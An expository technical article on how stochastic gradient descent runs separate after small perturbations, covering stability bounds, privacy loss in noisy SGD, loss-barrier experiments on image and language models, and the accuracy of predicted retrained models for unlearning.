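For a strongly convex loss and η ≤ 1/L, the factor is at most 1 − ημ. The expected gap also rises from zero and then levels off, but at no more than 2G/(μn), a limit that shrinks as the data set grows. In the guessing model with ten examples, changing one of them from −1 to 1 moves the best guess from 0 to 0.2. With η = 0.1, the expected gap is 0.13 after one epoch and 0.18 after two, and it levels off at 0.2, the distance between the two best guesses. With 1,000 examples, it would level off at 0.002.

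Convexity without strong convexity does not guarantee that the gap levels off. The factor is then 1, and the bound is 2ηGT/n, or 2ηGK after K epochs, regardless of the number of examples. The gap can equal this bound. If the loss on every example is a straight line, and the line for one example slopes up in the first data set and down in the second with steepness G, the gap grows by exactly 2ηG per epoch. This is an extreme case because straight-line losses have no minimum, but it satisfies every assumption of the theorem.

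On a non-convex loss, a constant step size and a factor of 1 + ηL allow exponential growth. Hardt and colleagues obtained a slower rate by using two facts about SGD. The probability that it draws the changed example within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, so the gap usually stays at zero for a while. If the step size is at most c/t at step t, the steps are already small when the gap starts to grow. For runs that have not drawn the changed example by step t₀, the expected gap is at most

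(2G/(L(n − 1))) × (T/t₀)^(cL),

so the exponential growth becomes growth by a power of T. For full gradient descent, which uses the changed example at the first step, they could not prove any reasonable bound for non-convex losses.

In the double well, a single example can send two runs to different minima. Suppose that every example has the double-well loss, except that the loss on one example also includes 0.01w in the first data set and −0.01w in the second. Both runs start on the hilltop, at w = 0, and stay there until they draw that example. With η = 0.1, that step moves them to −0.001 and 0.001, the starting points of the two runs in the table. They end up about 2 apart, although at any w the two training losses differ by only 0.02|w|/n. More data delays the separation but does not reduce it. Starting exactly on the hilltop is a special case. From w = 0.1, both runs would reach the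 same minimum, and the gap would stay tiny.

### Bounds that level off

Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved bounds of this kind that do not grow without limit as training continues, even for non-convex losses. Their main condition is that, for some m > 0 and A ≥ 0, the loss on every example satisfies

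(∇F(u) − ∇F(v))·(u − v) ≥ m‖u − v‖² − A

for all u and v. With A = 0 this is strong convexity. With a positive A, the loss can have hills and several minima in the middle, but far-apart points must still feel a pull towards each other. Any smooth loss that is strongly convex outside some ball qualifies, as do certain networks with one hidden layer.

For two runs on the same data, the bound follows in a few lines from the expansion of the squared gap. The condition makes the middle term at most −2ηm‖u − v‖² + 2ηA. If η is at most m/L², the last term is at most ηm‖u − v‖². Together they give

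‖u_new − v_new‖² ≤ (1 − ηm)‖u − v‖² + 2ηA.

Starting from a gap of zero, t steps give at most (1 − (1 − ηm)^t) × 2A/m. The theorem of Zhu and colleagues also covers one changed example. With constants collected into C, it bounds the squared distance by

(1 − (1 − ηm)^t) × (C/n + 2A/m).

"Distance" here means the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the two runs' parameters, which is the smallest root-mean-square gap over all ways of pairing their possible outcomes. The C/n term vanishes as the data set grows, but the 2A/m term remains.

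The condition holds on the double well with m = 1 and A = 4. The curvature of the double well has no upper limit, so the theorem does not cover it directly, but the recursion above applies to runs that stay between −1 and 1. It gives a limit of √8 ≈ 2.83 for the gap, while the true plateau is 2. The bound is a much poorer guide to when the gap grows. After one epoch with η = 0.1, it already allows a gap of 2.28, although the two runs that started at ±0.001 are only 0.005 apart.

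The term 2A/m is part of an upper bound, so the gap on a particular loss can be smaller. Two runs in the same basin, for example, have no lasting gap, even though A and m are the same. But the double well with one odd example can have a lasting gap, so no proof can remove the term for all losses that satisfy the condition.

If SGD adds random noise to every step, and the noise can in principle move the parameters anywhere, the bound of Zhu and colleagues still levels off, but its limit becomes proportional to B/n. The noise lets each run cross the hill in both directions, so the side it started on eventually stops affecting where it is likely to be. Two particular runs on the double well may still end up in different basins, but they have nearly the same probability of being in each basin, and the Wasserstein distance compares only these probabilities.

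Forgetting may take very long, as the estimates of escape times in an earlier section suggest. *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* (Farghly and Rebeschini, 2021) had already proved bounds that do not grow with time for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added Gaussian noise. Earlier bounds for SGLD grew indefinitely with the number of steps t, and the slowest grew like √(log t). In general, the constants in the 2021 bounds grow exponentially with quantities such as the smoothness of the loss. The bound for the actual algorithm also contains a term proportional to √η, where η is the step size, so the bound vanishes with more data only if the step size shrinks too. For full-batch training, it still grows with time.

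The table summarises what these upper bounds allow for two runs whose data differ in one example.

| Setting | As training continues | With more data, at a fixed number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, constant step (Hardt and colleagues) | levels off | shrinks like 1/n |
| Convex, constant step (Hardt and colleagues) | grows in proportion to T | shrinks like 1/n |
| Non-convex, step at most c/t (Hardt and colleagues) | grows like T^(cL) | shrinks like 1/n |
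| Non-convex but confining, constant step (Zhu and colleagues) | levels off | a part remains |
| The same with added noise (Zhu and colleagues) | levels off | shrinks like 1/n |

Researchers study this gap largely because a small one guarantees that the loss on new data stays close to the training loss. But the runs' parameters don't have to stay close for that to hold. *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) bounds the generalisation gap by analysing a perturbed version of SGD. One part of the bound depends on how flat the loss is and stays stable over the steps, whereas the corresponding part of earlier bounds increased.

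### The same pattern in privacy loss

Noisy SGD also protects the people whose records are in the training data. It limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to every step. The privacy loss measures how well an observer could tell which of two data sets, differing in one record, produced the model. The standard analysis assumes that the observer sees the parameters after every step, and its bound grows linearly with the number of epochs. Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, assumed that the observer sees only the final parameters and proved that, for smooth strongly convex losses, the bound converges exponentially fast to a limit. On a non-convex loss, the bound need not converge. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a non-convex loss that stores information about every earlier step in the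 digits of the current parameter, so the final model reveals as much as all the intermediate ones together. In tests with 10,000 training runs per experiment, the measured leakage matched the standard bound. Whether the losses of ordinary networks can leak this much remains open. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD Without Convexity and Smoothness*, proved that the bound does converge for non-convex losses if the parameters are kept in a bounded region. Their proof tracks the run gap with the same expansion factors and caps it at the region's diameter. The bound levels off later, and at a higher level, for non-convex losses than for convex ones. This result does not contradict Annamalai's, because it requires a gradient that changes continuously with the parameters, and the rounding in Annamalai's loss makes the gradient jump.

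## Do the training runs of real neural networks separate in this way?

Two nearly identical copies of a real network do drift apart when they train on the same data, and in several experiments the distance between them levels off. Copies of an image classifier separate most easily at the start of training, while language models can stay sensitive to small differences for much longer. Near the hilltop of the double well, the distance grew by a constant factor per step, but in real networks it does not.

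### Perturbing one copy of a network

Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, or 64 epochs. At a chosen step they copied the network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and finished training both on the same batches in the same order, with the same random alterations to the images. Without the change to the weights, the two copies ended up identical.

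Perturbations are measured relative to the size of the weights at initialisation. At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01 per cent produced a large loss barrier, which is a rise in the training loss along the straight line between the two final networks. Changing a single weight out of roughly a million also produced a large barrier, although this change is smaller than the random variation that computer hardware introduces. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) had already reported that flipping the last bit of one weight in the first layer led to a substantially different final model.

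This sensitivity faded quickly. The same perturbations caused much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them after 125 steps, which is a third of an epoch and 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10 per cent produced any barrier. A longer warm-up (the initial period in which the step size rises gradually) and a wider, shallower network both made the runs more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers after a perturbation at initialisation.

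### What a loss barrier shows

For two sets of parameters u and v, the barrier is the largest value of

F(αu + (1 − α)v) − αF(u) − (1 − α)F(v)

for α between 0 and 1. By the definition of convexity, this is never above zero on a convex loss, so a positive barrier proves that the loss is not convex along that line. On the double well, the barrier between the two minima is 1/4, the height of the hill.

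Kwok and colleagues take a positive barrier to mean that two networks lie in different convex basins, and a barrier of zero to mean that they share one. The second inference is an assumption, since the barrier is measured along only one line. A positive barrier also doesn't mean that the loss rises on every path between the networks. In the two-weight network, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both minima with a barrier of 0.16 between them, but the network's curve of minima connects them without any rise in loss.

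Barriers can also arise between networks that compute the same function, because reordering a network's hidden neurons moves its parameters without changing its predictions. Kwok and colleagues checked for this with an algorithm that reorders one network's neurons to match the other's. The barriers did not fall, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions, although a better matching algorithm might still lower them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) adds evidence that the difference is real. As the perturbations during training got larger, the barrier between the final networks rose, and at the same time the main directions of their weight matrices stopped agreeing.

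### The growth has no constant rate

Kwok and colleagues also measured the distance and the barrier between the copies during training. They write that both grew throughout, and do not mention a plateau. Neither grew exponentially. The curves for perturbations of different sizes were so similar that the researchers averaged them.

With constant negative curvature, by contrast, the distance between the copies would grow about 70-billion-fold over 25,000 steps, even at 0.1 per cent per step. A perturbation 100 times larger would also leave the copies 100 times further apart, as long as the growth lasted.

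The result is consistent with curvature causing the growth. For SGD without momentum, the recursion in the previous section implies that copies trained on the same batches can move apart only if the loss between them curves downward in some direction or upward by more than 2/η. So curvature must cause the growth, but its effect must change during training. Kwok and colleagues leave open which mechanism sets the rate.

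Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from eight random starts. Each start had several copies that were identical up to step 200 of 9,536. At that step, one copy's batch had a different text in one of its 256 rows, but all later batches were the same. The table gives the average distance between the altered and unaltered copies for one of the inserted texts, and the implied growth rate, which changes during training.

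| Step | Distance between the copies | Average growth per step since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 249 | 1.38 | |
| 299 | 8.72 | 3.8% |
| 5,049 | 219.7 | 0.07% |
| 9,535 | 236.9 | 0.002% |

The distance grew rapidly at first and then levelled off, reaching over 90 per cent of its final value by the middle of training. The step size also shrank during training, which may have slowed the growth, but at step 5,049 it was still about half its peak, large enough for the copies to move much further apart.

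At the end of training, the distance between the altered copies and their twins was 44 per cent of the distance between two runs from different random starts, but the barrier was only 3 per cent as high (0.148 against 4.93). Speck and Shepard conclude that the altered run moved without leaving its basin. Fifty steps after the text was inserted, the copies that had trained on a passage predicted it better than copies that had trained on a different one. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect this advantage, although the distance between the altered copies and their twins had grown more than a hundredfold.

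Runs can therefore be far apart and still behave similarly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. Each seed set both the initial weights and the order of the data. Apart from some outliers, training progressed very consistently.

### Rounding errors are enough

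Sun, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis*, perturbed training by the smallest amount a computer can represent. At each step they divided the step size by an odd number k and multiplied the gradient by k. This leaves the update mathematically unchanged, but rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can alter its last digit.

In one experiment, ResNet-56 was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs from the same initial weights, with each combination of six values of k and six batch orders. Test accuracy ranged from 92.99 to 93.87 per cent over the 36 runs. The standard deviation was almost the same between values of k (0.16 percentage points) as between batch orders (0.17). Yet changing k only alters the rounding, which changes the gradient by about one part in eight million, while choosing a different batch changes the gradient by about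 27 times its own size, more than 200 million times as much.

One would expect this if the gap grows until something other than its starting size limits it. Sun and colleagues also tracked the relative difference between the weights, which rose quickly and then stopped growing in later epochs. The step size in this experiment fell tenfold every 40 epochs, which could explain the plateau, but a one-layer network with a fixed step size showed the same pattern.

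They then varied the step size η and adjusted the number of steps T to keep ηT constant. If a constant negative curvature −c had caused the growth, this would have made little difference, since the gap grows by a factor of about exp(cηT) over T steps. But below a certain step size, the rounding errors shrank. This suggests that the growth came from steps too large for the steepest directions, the same instability that makes the training loss oscillate. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a run with smaller steps takes a different path and might avoid regions of negative curvature.

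### Perturbations early and late in training

*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) compared perturbations at the start of training with perturbations near its end. The main experiments used a network with 83 parameters that classifies iris flowers into three species. Every step used the full training set, so there was no gradient noise.

With a small step size of 0.01, the loss fell steadily, and the distance between runs changed irregularly with a slow upward trend, rather than growing exponentially or shrinking. This held for perturbations from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻². The researchers first suspected that the runs were wandering at random along flat directions. But a wandering weight should travel a long path and end up close to where it started, and the researchers found no weights that did this. They think it more likely that the usual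 classification loss keeps pushing the weights outward to make the predictions more confident, which moves separate runs further apart.

With a step size of 1, many runs separated exponentially at first. The average rate was 0.33, or about 39 per cent growth per step. If a constant negative curvature of size 0.39 had caused this, the gap between runs would have grown about six-million-fold over 4,000 steps at a step size of 0.01. The experiments with small steps showed nothing close to that, so the step size matters in its own right, as it did for Sun and colleagues. A follow-up, *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, found that exponential growth appears only above a certain step size, and that training was most efficient near the step size at which almost every starting point had become sensitive.

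For a network with about 50,000 weights trained on 5,000 handwritten digits, the distance between runs rose quickly at medium and large step sizes, then slowly levelled off at a value that depended on the step size. This is the clearest case of a rise and plateau without gradient noise or a shrinking step size. The distance also went through a phase of exponential growth at a step size for which the loss fell steadily, so runs can separate without visible instability in the loss.

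When the perturbation came after 4,000 steps, with the small step size, the distance usually stayed flat or decreased slowly, and occasionally it rose. On a strongly convex loss, it would have shrunk geometrically.

### How long the sensitive phase lasts

The idea of copying a partly trained network goes back to Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained the copies on different batch orders and different random alterations of the images, rather than perturbing the weights, and measured the barrier in error rate rather than loss. Only the smallest network was stable when copied at initialisation. For the others, the error along the line between the trained copies rose to the level of random guessing.

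The barrier disappeared when the network was copied later in training. ResNet-20 became stable after 3 per cent of training, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger set of images, after 20 per cent. This stability came from the state of the network when it was copied, not from the copies having fewer steps left in which to separate. When Frankle and colleagues retrained copies of two CIFAR-10 networks for the full number of steps, restarting the step-size schedule, the barriers were the same.

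Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, found that the first two to three epochs of training determined which basin a network ended in. Their copies of a network also trained on different batches, a much stronger disturbance than a single small change to the weights. This difference may explain why Kwok and colleagues saw sensitivity fall even earlier.

Language models do not follow this timetable. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps. At ten points during training they copied the model, perturbed the copy's weights by a factor of 10⁻⁵, and continued both runs on the same batches. After 200 steps, they compared the two runs' next updates. When the copy was made at step 2,000, the updates differed by 96 per cent of their size, so the runs were moving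 in almost unrelated directions. When it was made at step 4,000, the updates differed by 4 per cent.

After 1,000 steps, the parameters of the copies from step 2,000 differed by about 40 per cent, compared with less than 1.5 per cent for those from step 4,000. The average losses of the two copies never differed by more than 0.06, but after 200 steps a perturbation at step 2,000 had changed 36 per cent of the model's top predictions for the next token. A model often gives two tokens nearly equal probability, so a change in which one ranks first barely affects the loss.

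In runs from two other random starts, the most sensitive of the checkpoints compared was at step 1,500 in one and step 3,500 in the other. In all three runs, it fell between 30 and 70 per cent of the way through training, far later than in the image classifiers. The optimiser, AdamW, also stores running averages of past gradients, and perturbing those had about the same effect as perturbing the weights. Liu and colleagues saw the same contrast between sensitive and stable points when they continued training OLMo, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, although its top predictions changed much less, by about 2 per cent on average.

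Smaller steps may explain much of the later stability. Over the ten points in the main run, the correlation between the step size and the eventual difference in updates was 0.98. Liu and colleagues also suppressed the separation by damping the optimiser at the most sensitive times, partly through smaller steps. The share of changed predictions then fell from 36 per cent to 0.8 per cent, but the validation loss was 4.03 instead of 3.92.

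### How convex is late training?

If late training were like training on a convex loss, there would be no loss barrier between two copies of the network, and the copies would never move farther apart if trained with small steps on the same batches.

The copies that Frankle and colleagues trained on different batches and the perturbations of Kwok and colleagues both provide good evidence that there is no barrier for image classifiers. Fort and colleagues tested the comparison more directly by replacing a partly trained network with its linear approximation around the current weights. The outputs then depend linearly on the weights, which makes the usual losses convex. When they made the replacement after 15 to 45 per cent of training, the linear version performed as well as the full network.

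Copies of a network can end up far apart even when there is almost no barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a similar set with fewer classes. Perturbations of 0.001, 0.1 and 1 per cent at the start of fine-tuning left the copies 39.4, 39.5 and 40.4 apart, while the barrier was zero to two decimal places. A perturbation after 10 per cent of fine-tuning still led to a distance of about 38. The smallest perturbation grew to almost the same distance as one a thousand times larger, which can't happen on a convex loss with sufficiently small steps. Either the steps were too large for the steepest directions, or the loss curved downward somewhere along the path. The barrier can't be used to tell which, because it is measured only along the line between the two finished networks.

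Pre-training did not make every model more stable either. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on several language tasks, the last checkpoint of pre-training led to the largest barriers on two of them. Among the image models they fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the one with extra training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as a model of the same size without it. Later checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo also produced higher barriers when fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

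In Fort and colleagues' full network, the features that the linear approximation depends on kept changing at a steady rate after the early phase, so the real run does not follow the path of the linear one even if both reach the same accuracy. A convex approximation from late in training may therefore predict how well the final model performs but be wrong about its parameters.

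## Why does the error of a predicted retrained model fall for logistic regression and rise for a neural network?

On a strongly convex loss, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, each training step shrinks both the effect of earlier examples and any mistake in the estimate of that effect. In a neural network, many directions have almost no curvature, so old mistakes persist, and negative curvature can enlarge them. For both kinds of model, the error starts at zero because the two runs are identical before training, so it has to rise before it can fall. A theorem supports the later fall on logistic regression more than measurements do.

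### Carrying one example's effect through training

The aim is to predict the parameters that training would have produced without a given example. Qiao and colleagues define retraining as a run that starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches in the same order, except that the removed example is missing from its batch. The other examples in that batch keep their weight of η/B.

Let w be the parameters of the original run and v those of the retrained run. In a step that does not involve the removed example, the gap v − w changes by the linearised recursion from an earlier section, which multiplies it by I − ηH. In a step that does involve it, the original run also moves by −(η/B)∇ℓ(w), where ℓ is the loss on the removed example. The retrained run does not, so the gap grows by (η/B)∇ℓ(w). Repeating this over K epochs gives the predicted change

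a = Σ (I − ηH_T) ⋯ (I − ηH_{t+1}) (η/B)∇ℓ(w_t),

where the sum runs over the K steps t that used the example. Each term is one use of the example, carried through all later steps. The approximation error is the length of v − w − a at the end of training.

The calculation doesn't require storing a Hessian. It needs only products of a Hessian with a vector, which take about as much compute as a few gradients. Removing several examples means adding up their vectors. For Qiao and colleagues' image classifier with 11 million parameters, computing the vector for one example took 185 seconds and adding it to the model took 0.6 milliseconds, while retraining took 469 seconds.

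### Where the error comes from

Let e = v − w − a. Subtracting the prediction's recursion from the exact one gives, for each step,

e_new = (I − ηH)e − ηr + (η/B)[∇ℓ(v) − ∇ℓ(w)],

where the last term appears only in steps that use the removed example. The vector r is the linearisation error, the part of the gradient difference that H(v − w) does not capture. It is zero for a quadratic loss and otherwise grows roughly with the square of the gap.

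So the old error passes through the same matrix as the gap, and each step adds new error for as long as the two runs are apart. Qiao and colleagues bound the matrix by

ρ = max{|1 − η × smallest curvature|, |1 − η × largest curvature|}

and bound the new error through their Lemma 2, which caps the gap. If the step size shrinks by a factor q at every step, the gap after t steps is at most 2ηG(1 − q^t)/(1 − q). For m removed examples, they conclude that the approximation error is at most of order

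ηGm ρ^(nK/B).

On a strongly convex loss with η below 2/(μ + L), ρ is below 1 and this expression shrinks with every epoch. With negative curvature, ρ is above 1 and the expression grows.

The bound tends to zero only if ρ stays a fixed amount below 1, but a shrinking step size pushes 1 − ημ towards 1. With an initial η of 0.05, μ = 0.5 and q = 0.995, the product of the factors 1 − ημ never falls below about 0.0065, however long training lasts. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that ρ approaches 1 as the number of steps goes to infinity and that the bound then becomes a constant. They argue that real training stops long before that. With a constant step size, ρ does stay below 1, but every epoch then adds new error, so the total settles above zero.

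### A rise, a fall and a plateau on the bowl

The guessing model with ten examples shows how the error changes over the whole of training. Suppose someone wants to remove one of the five examples equal to −1. Training starts at w = 10 with η = 0.1 and uses all the examples in every step, so one step is one epoch.

| Epochs | Actual change from removal | Predicted change | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
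| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.395 | 0.358 | 0.037 |
| 30 | 0.271 | 0.237 | 0.034 |
| 50 | 0.148 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.011 |

The error rises for about 22 epochs, falls to less than a third of its peak and levels off at 0.0111. Early in training, the removed example has a large gradient because w is far from −1, so removing it changes the run a lot. Later steps shrink this change, and the error shrinks with it.

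The error doesn't reach zero because the prediction uses the Hessian of all ten examples, including the one removed. At the end of training, the actual change is 1/9, the mean of the nine remaining examples, but the prediction is 1/10. With n examples, the final error would be 1/(n(n − 1)), about one millionth for n = 1,000. A run that starts at the minimum, w = 0, has no large early gradients, and its error rises and then levels off, without falling.

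### A prediction that misses the other basin

On the double well, the error can rise without ever falling. Suppose the removed example affects only one early step, moving the original run from w = −0.001 to w = 0.001, while the retrained run stays at −0.001. Both then follow gradient descent with η = 0.1 and ten steps per epoch, like the two runs on either side of the hilltop in an earlier section. The prediction multiplies the initial difference of 0.002 by 1.1 − 0.3w² at each step, where w is the position of the original run.

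| Epoch | Actual gap | Predicted gap | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.090 | below 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.586 | 0.542 | 0.044 |
| 7 | 1.266 | 0.803 | 0.463 |
| 8 | 1.838 | 0.325 | 1.514 |
| 9 | 1.980 | 0.046 | 1.934 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 0.005 | 1.993 |

For five epochs the prediction is accurate to about 1 per cent, even though the curvature is negative and the gap between the original and retrained runs grows more than a hundredfold. The formula includes negative curvature, so that alone does not make the prediction inaccurate. The prediction fails when the runs are far enough apart for the curvature to differ between them, because it uses only the Hessians along the original run. Once that run is in its basin, each step multiplies the predicted gap by about 0.8. The predicted effect of removing the example therefore shrinks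 almost to zero, while the retrained run is in the other basin.

The outcome on this non-convex loss depends on where the retrained run ends up. If that run had started at w = 0.0005 instead of −0.001, both runs would have ended at w = 1, and the error would have risen and then returned to zero.

### The experiment with 1 to 100 epochs

Qiao and colleagues tested two small classifiers on 1,000 handwritten digits. The convex model was a logistic regression with 7,850 parameters and a penalty coefficient of 0.5, which makes the loss strongly convex, and the non-convex model was a convolutional network with 21,840 parameters. Both used a step size of 0.05. The regression used batches of 32, or about 32 steps per epoch, and the network used batches of 64, or about 16 steps per epoch. In the main experiments they trained the regression for 15 epochs and the network for 20. In the epoch experiment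 they varied the training length from 1 to 100 epochs, removed 5 or 20 per cent of the data, and measured the distance between the predicted and the retrained parameters.

They describe the result differently in the figure caption and in the text. In the caption of the figure, which covers both models, they write that the error accumulates as epochs increase and that this growth is acceptable with a suitable step size. In the text, they write that the distance converges to a constant. They attribute a fall in error on convex models to their theorem and say that on non-convex models the error rises and then stabilises.

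The caption and the text are compatible if the regression's error rose early and then settled, as it does on the bowl. A theorem about an upper bound cannot prove that the measured error fell, because the error can rise while the bound above it falls. The experiment also used a single random seed, so it doesn't show how much the curves vary between runs.

The regression's error should still settle quickly. If the penalty adds a curvature of 0.5 in every direction, each step multiplies old effects by at most 0.975 in the flattest directions. With a constant step size, at most 44 per cent of an earlier effect remains there after one epoch, and less than 2 per cent after five. The effects of early training, including any errors made then, have therefore almost disappeared well before epoch 15.

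### Can near-zero eigenvalues explain the plateau?

Qiao and colleagues attribute the plateau in the network's error to the many Hessian eigenvalues that approach zero during training, a pattern that Sagun and colleagues measured. In a direction with zero curvature, a step multiplies the old error by exactly 1. This explains why the error persists instead of shrinking as it does for logistic regression, but not why it grows.

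The error could grow for three reasons. The first is negative curvature. At a constant step size η of 0.05, a curvature of −0.01 would multiply an error by 2.2 over the network's 1,600 steps in 100 epochs, and a curvature of −0.1 would multiply it by about 2,900. The second is curvature above 2/η, which is 40 here. The third is the new linearisation error added at every step while the runs differ, which accumulates in flat directions because nothing removes it.

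They also argue that the error grows more slowly as the largest eigenvalue falls. This is correct if that eigenvalue is above 2/η. Below 1/η, lowering it makes the error shrink more slowly, because a smaller positive curvature c brings the factor 1 − ηc closer to 1.

The error can stop growing for reasons that have little to do with eigenvalues. Qiao and colleagues describe the network as overfitted, so it probably fits most of its 1,000 digits closely. Gradients on well-fitted examples are small. If both runs have nearly stopped moving, the distance between them and the error in predicting that distance also stop changing. On the double well, the error levels off in this way even though the curvature at the minima is 2, far from zero.

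### The effect of a shrinking step size

The shrinking step size could be an even simpler explanation. An earlier draft by Qiao and colleagues gives 0.995 as the usual decay rate in their experiments. If the step size shrinks by this factor at every step, as Lemma 2 assumes, it drops below 1 per cent of its initial value after 919 steps, or about 29 epochs for the regression and 57 for the network. Both curves would then be flat for much of the experiment, whatever the shape of the loss. If the decay happens only once per epoch, the step size is still 61 per cent of its initial value after 100 epochs and explains much less.

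The cap in Lemma 2 is too loose to explain the height of the plateau. With η = 0.05 and q = 0.995, the cap is 20G, where G bounds the gradient norm. The network's error was 0.90 after 20 epochs with 30 per cent of the data removed, so the cap would be close to the measured error only if no gradient norm exceeded about 0.05.

One experiment compared training with and without step-size decay over 25 epochs, with 20 per cent of the data removed. Errors were generally smaller with decay, but the network's error tended to stabilise even at a constant step size, so decay is not the only cause of the stabilising. However, 25 epochs are only about 400 steps for the network, and Qiao and colleagues add that the error was still increasing, which they attribute to a few large eigenvalues.

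Another test used half the network's original step size, 0.025, for 50 and 500 epochs. The error stayed below that of the original 20 epochs at 0.05. Whether this is strong evidence against steady growth again depends on the decay, because the sum of all step sizes measures how far training can progress. With decay at every step, the sum is 5 for the 500-epoch run and 8 for the 20-epoch run, so a smaller error is expected. With decay once per epoch, the sums are about 73 and 15, and the result would show that the growth had stopped.

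Separating these explanations would require training at a constant step size for all 100 epochs and recording both the error and the gap between the original and retrained runs. If the gap kept growing and the prediction followed it, curvature along the original path would be responsible. If the prediction levelled off or shrank while the gap grew, as on the double well, the linearisation would have failed.

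### Step size and the number of removed examples

The two models also differ in how their error depends on the step size. The table gives the approximation error after 15 epochs for the logistic regression and 20 for the neural network.

| Step size | Regression, 5% removed | Regression, 20% removed | Network, 5% removed | Network, 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.015 | 0.058 |
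| 0.01 | 0.052 | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.257 |
| 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.149 | 0.380 | 0.584 |
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.154 | 0.795 | 1.722 |
| 0.3 | 17.48 | 28.45 | 393.4 | 1,647 |

When the step size rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the error with 20 per cent of the data removed grows by about a fifth for the regression and almost sevenfold for the network. A larger step size moves the parameters further in the same number of epochs. The regression has nearly reached its minimum by then, so moving further changes little. The network has no single minimum to settle at, and its error keeps growing with the distance travelled. At the smallest step size, the network has a smaller error than the regression, probably because it has barely moved from its starting point.

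At a step size of 0.3, both errors explode. In a finer scan of step sizes on the same digits, Qiao and colleagues found that the error grew extremely slowly up to 0.25 and exponentially beyond it. If the largest curvature equals 2/η at η = 0.25, it is about 8.

The columns for 5 and 20 per cent give a rough test of linearisation error. If the effects of the removed examples point in random directions, the gap between the runs grows with the square root of the number removed. The linearisation error depends on the square of the gap, so removing four times as many examples should multiply it by four. For the network, the ratio is 3.9 at a step size of 0.005 and 3.7 at 0.01, but only 1.5 at 0.05. The low ratio at 0.05 fits a gap that no longer depends on the size of the disturbance, like the runs in the previous section that drifted equally far apart after small and large perturbations. The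 regression complicates the test, because its ratio is only 2.3 to 2.5 at every stable step size even though its loss has a single minimum. Some of its error must come from a source other than linearisation. One candidate is gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradients, because the gradients were clipped in training but the prediction treats them as unclipped.

### Predictions that use only the finished model

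Older methods ignore the training path and start from the trained minimum w*. In Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, the starting point is a Newton step,

predicted parameters = w* − H⁻¹∇F_r(w*),

where F_r is the training loss on the remaining examples and H is its Hessian at w*. If F_r were quadratic, this would land exactly on its minimum. Otherwise, they show, the approximation error is at most

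(Q/2) ‖H⁻¹‖ × (distance between the original and the retrained minimum)²,

where Q limits how fast the Hessian changes with the parameters.

On a strongly convex loss, both factors are under control. The inverse Hessian has size at most 1/μ. At w* the gradients of all the examples cancel, so the gradient of F_r has length at most Gm/(n − m), and strong convexity puts the two minima at most Gm/(μ(n − m)) apart. Together these give

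error ≤ QG²m² / (2μ³(n − m)²).

The number of epochs does not appear because both runs are assumed to have reached their minima. The error shrinks like 1/n² as the data set size n grows.

Neither step works for a non-convex loss. An eigenvalue near zero makes the inverse Hessian enormous, and the retrained minimum may be in a different basin. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty of strength λ when they compute the Hessian and keep all parameters within a distance R of the origin. Their bound becomes

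2R(QR + λ)/(λ + c),

where c is the smallest eigenvalue of H. It depends on neither the size of the data set nor the number of removed examples. If c is zero or negative, the bound is at least 2R, the largest possible distance between two models in the allowed region. As a worst-case guarantee, that is no better than leaving the trained model unchanged, which also has an error of at most 2R. The prediction may do much better in practice, but the convex and non-convex bounds show how much of the guarantee comes from having a single minimum with curvature in every direction.

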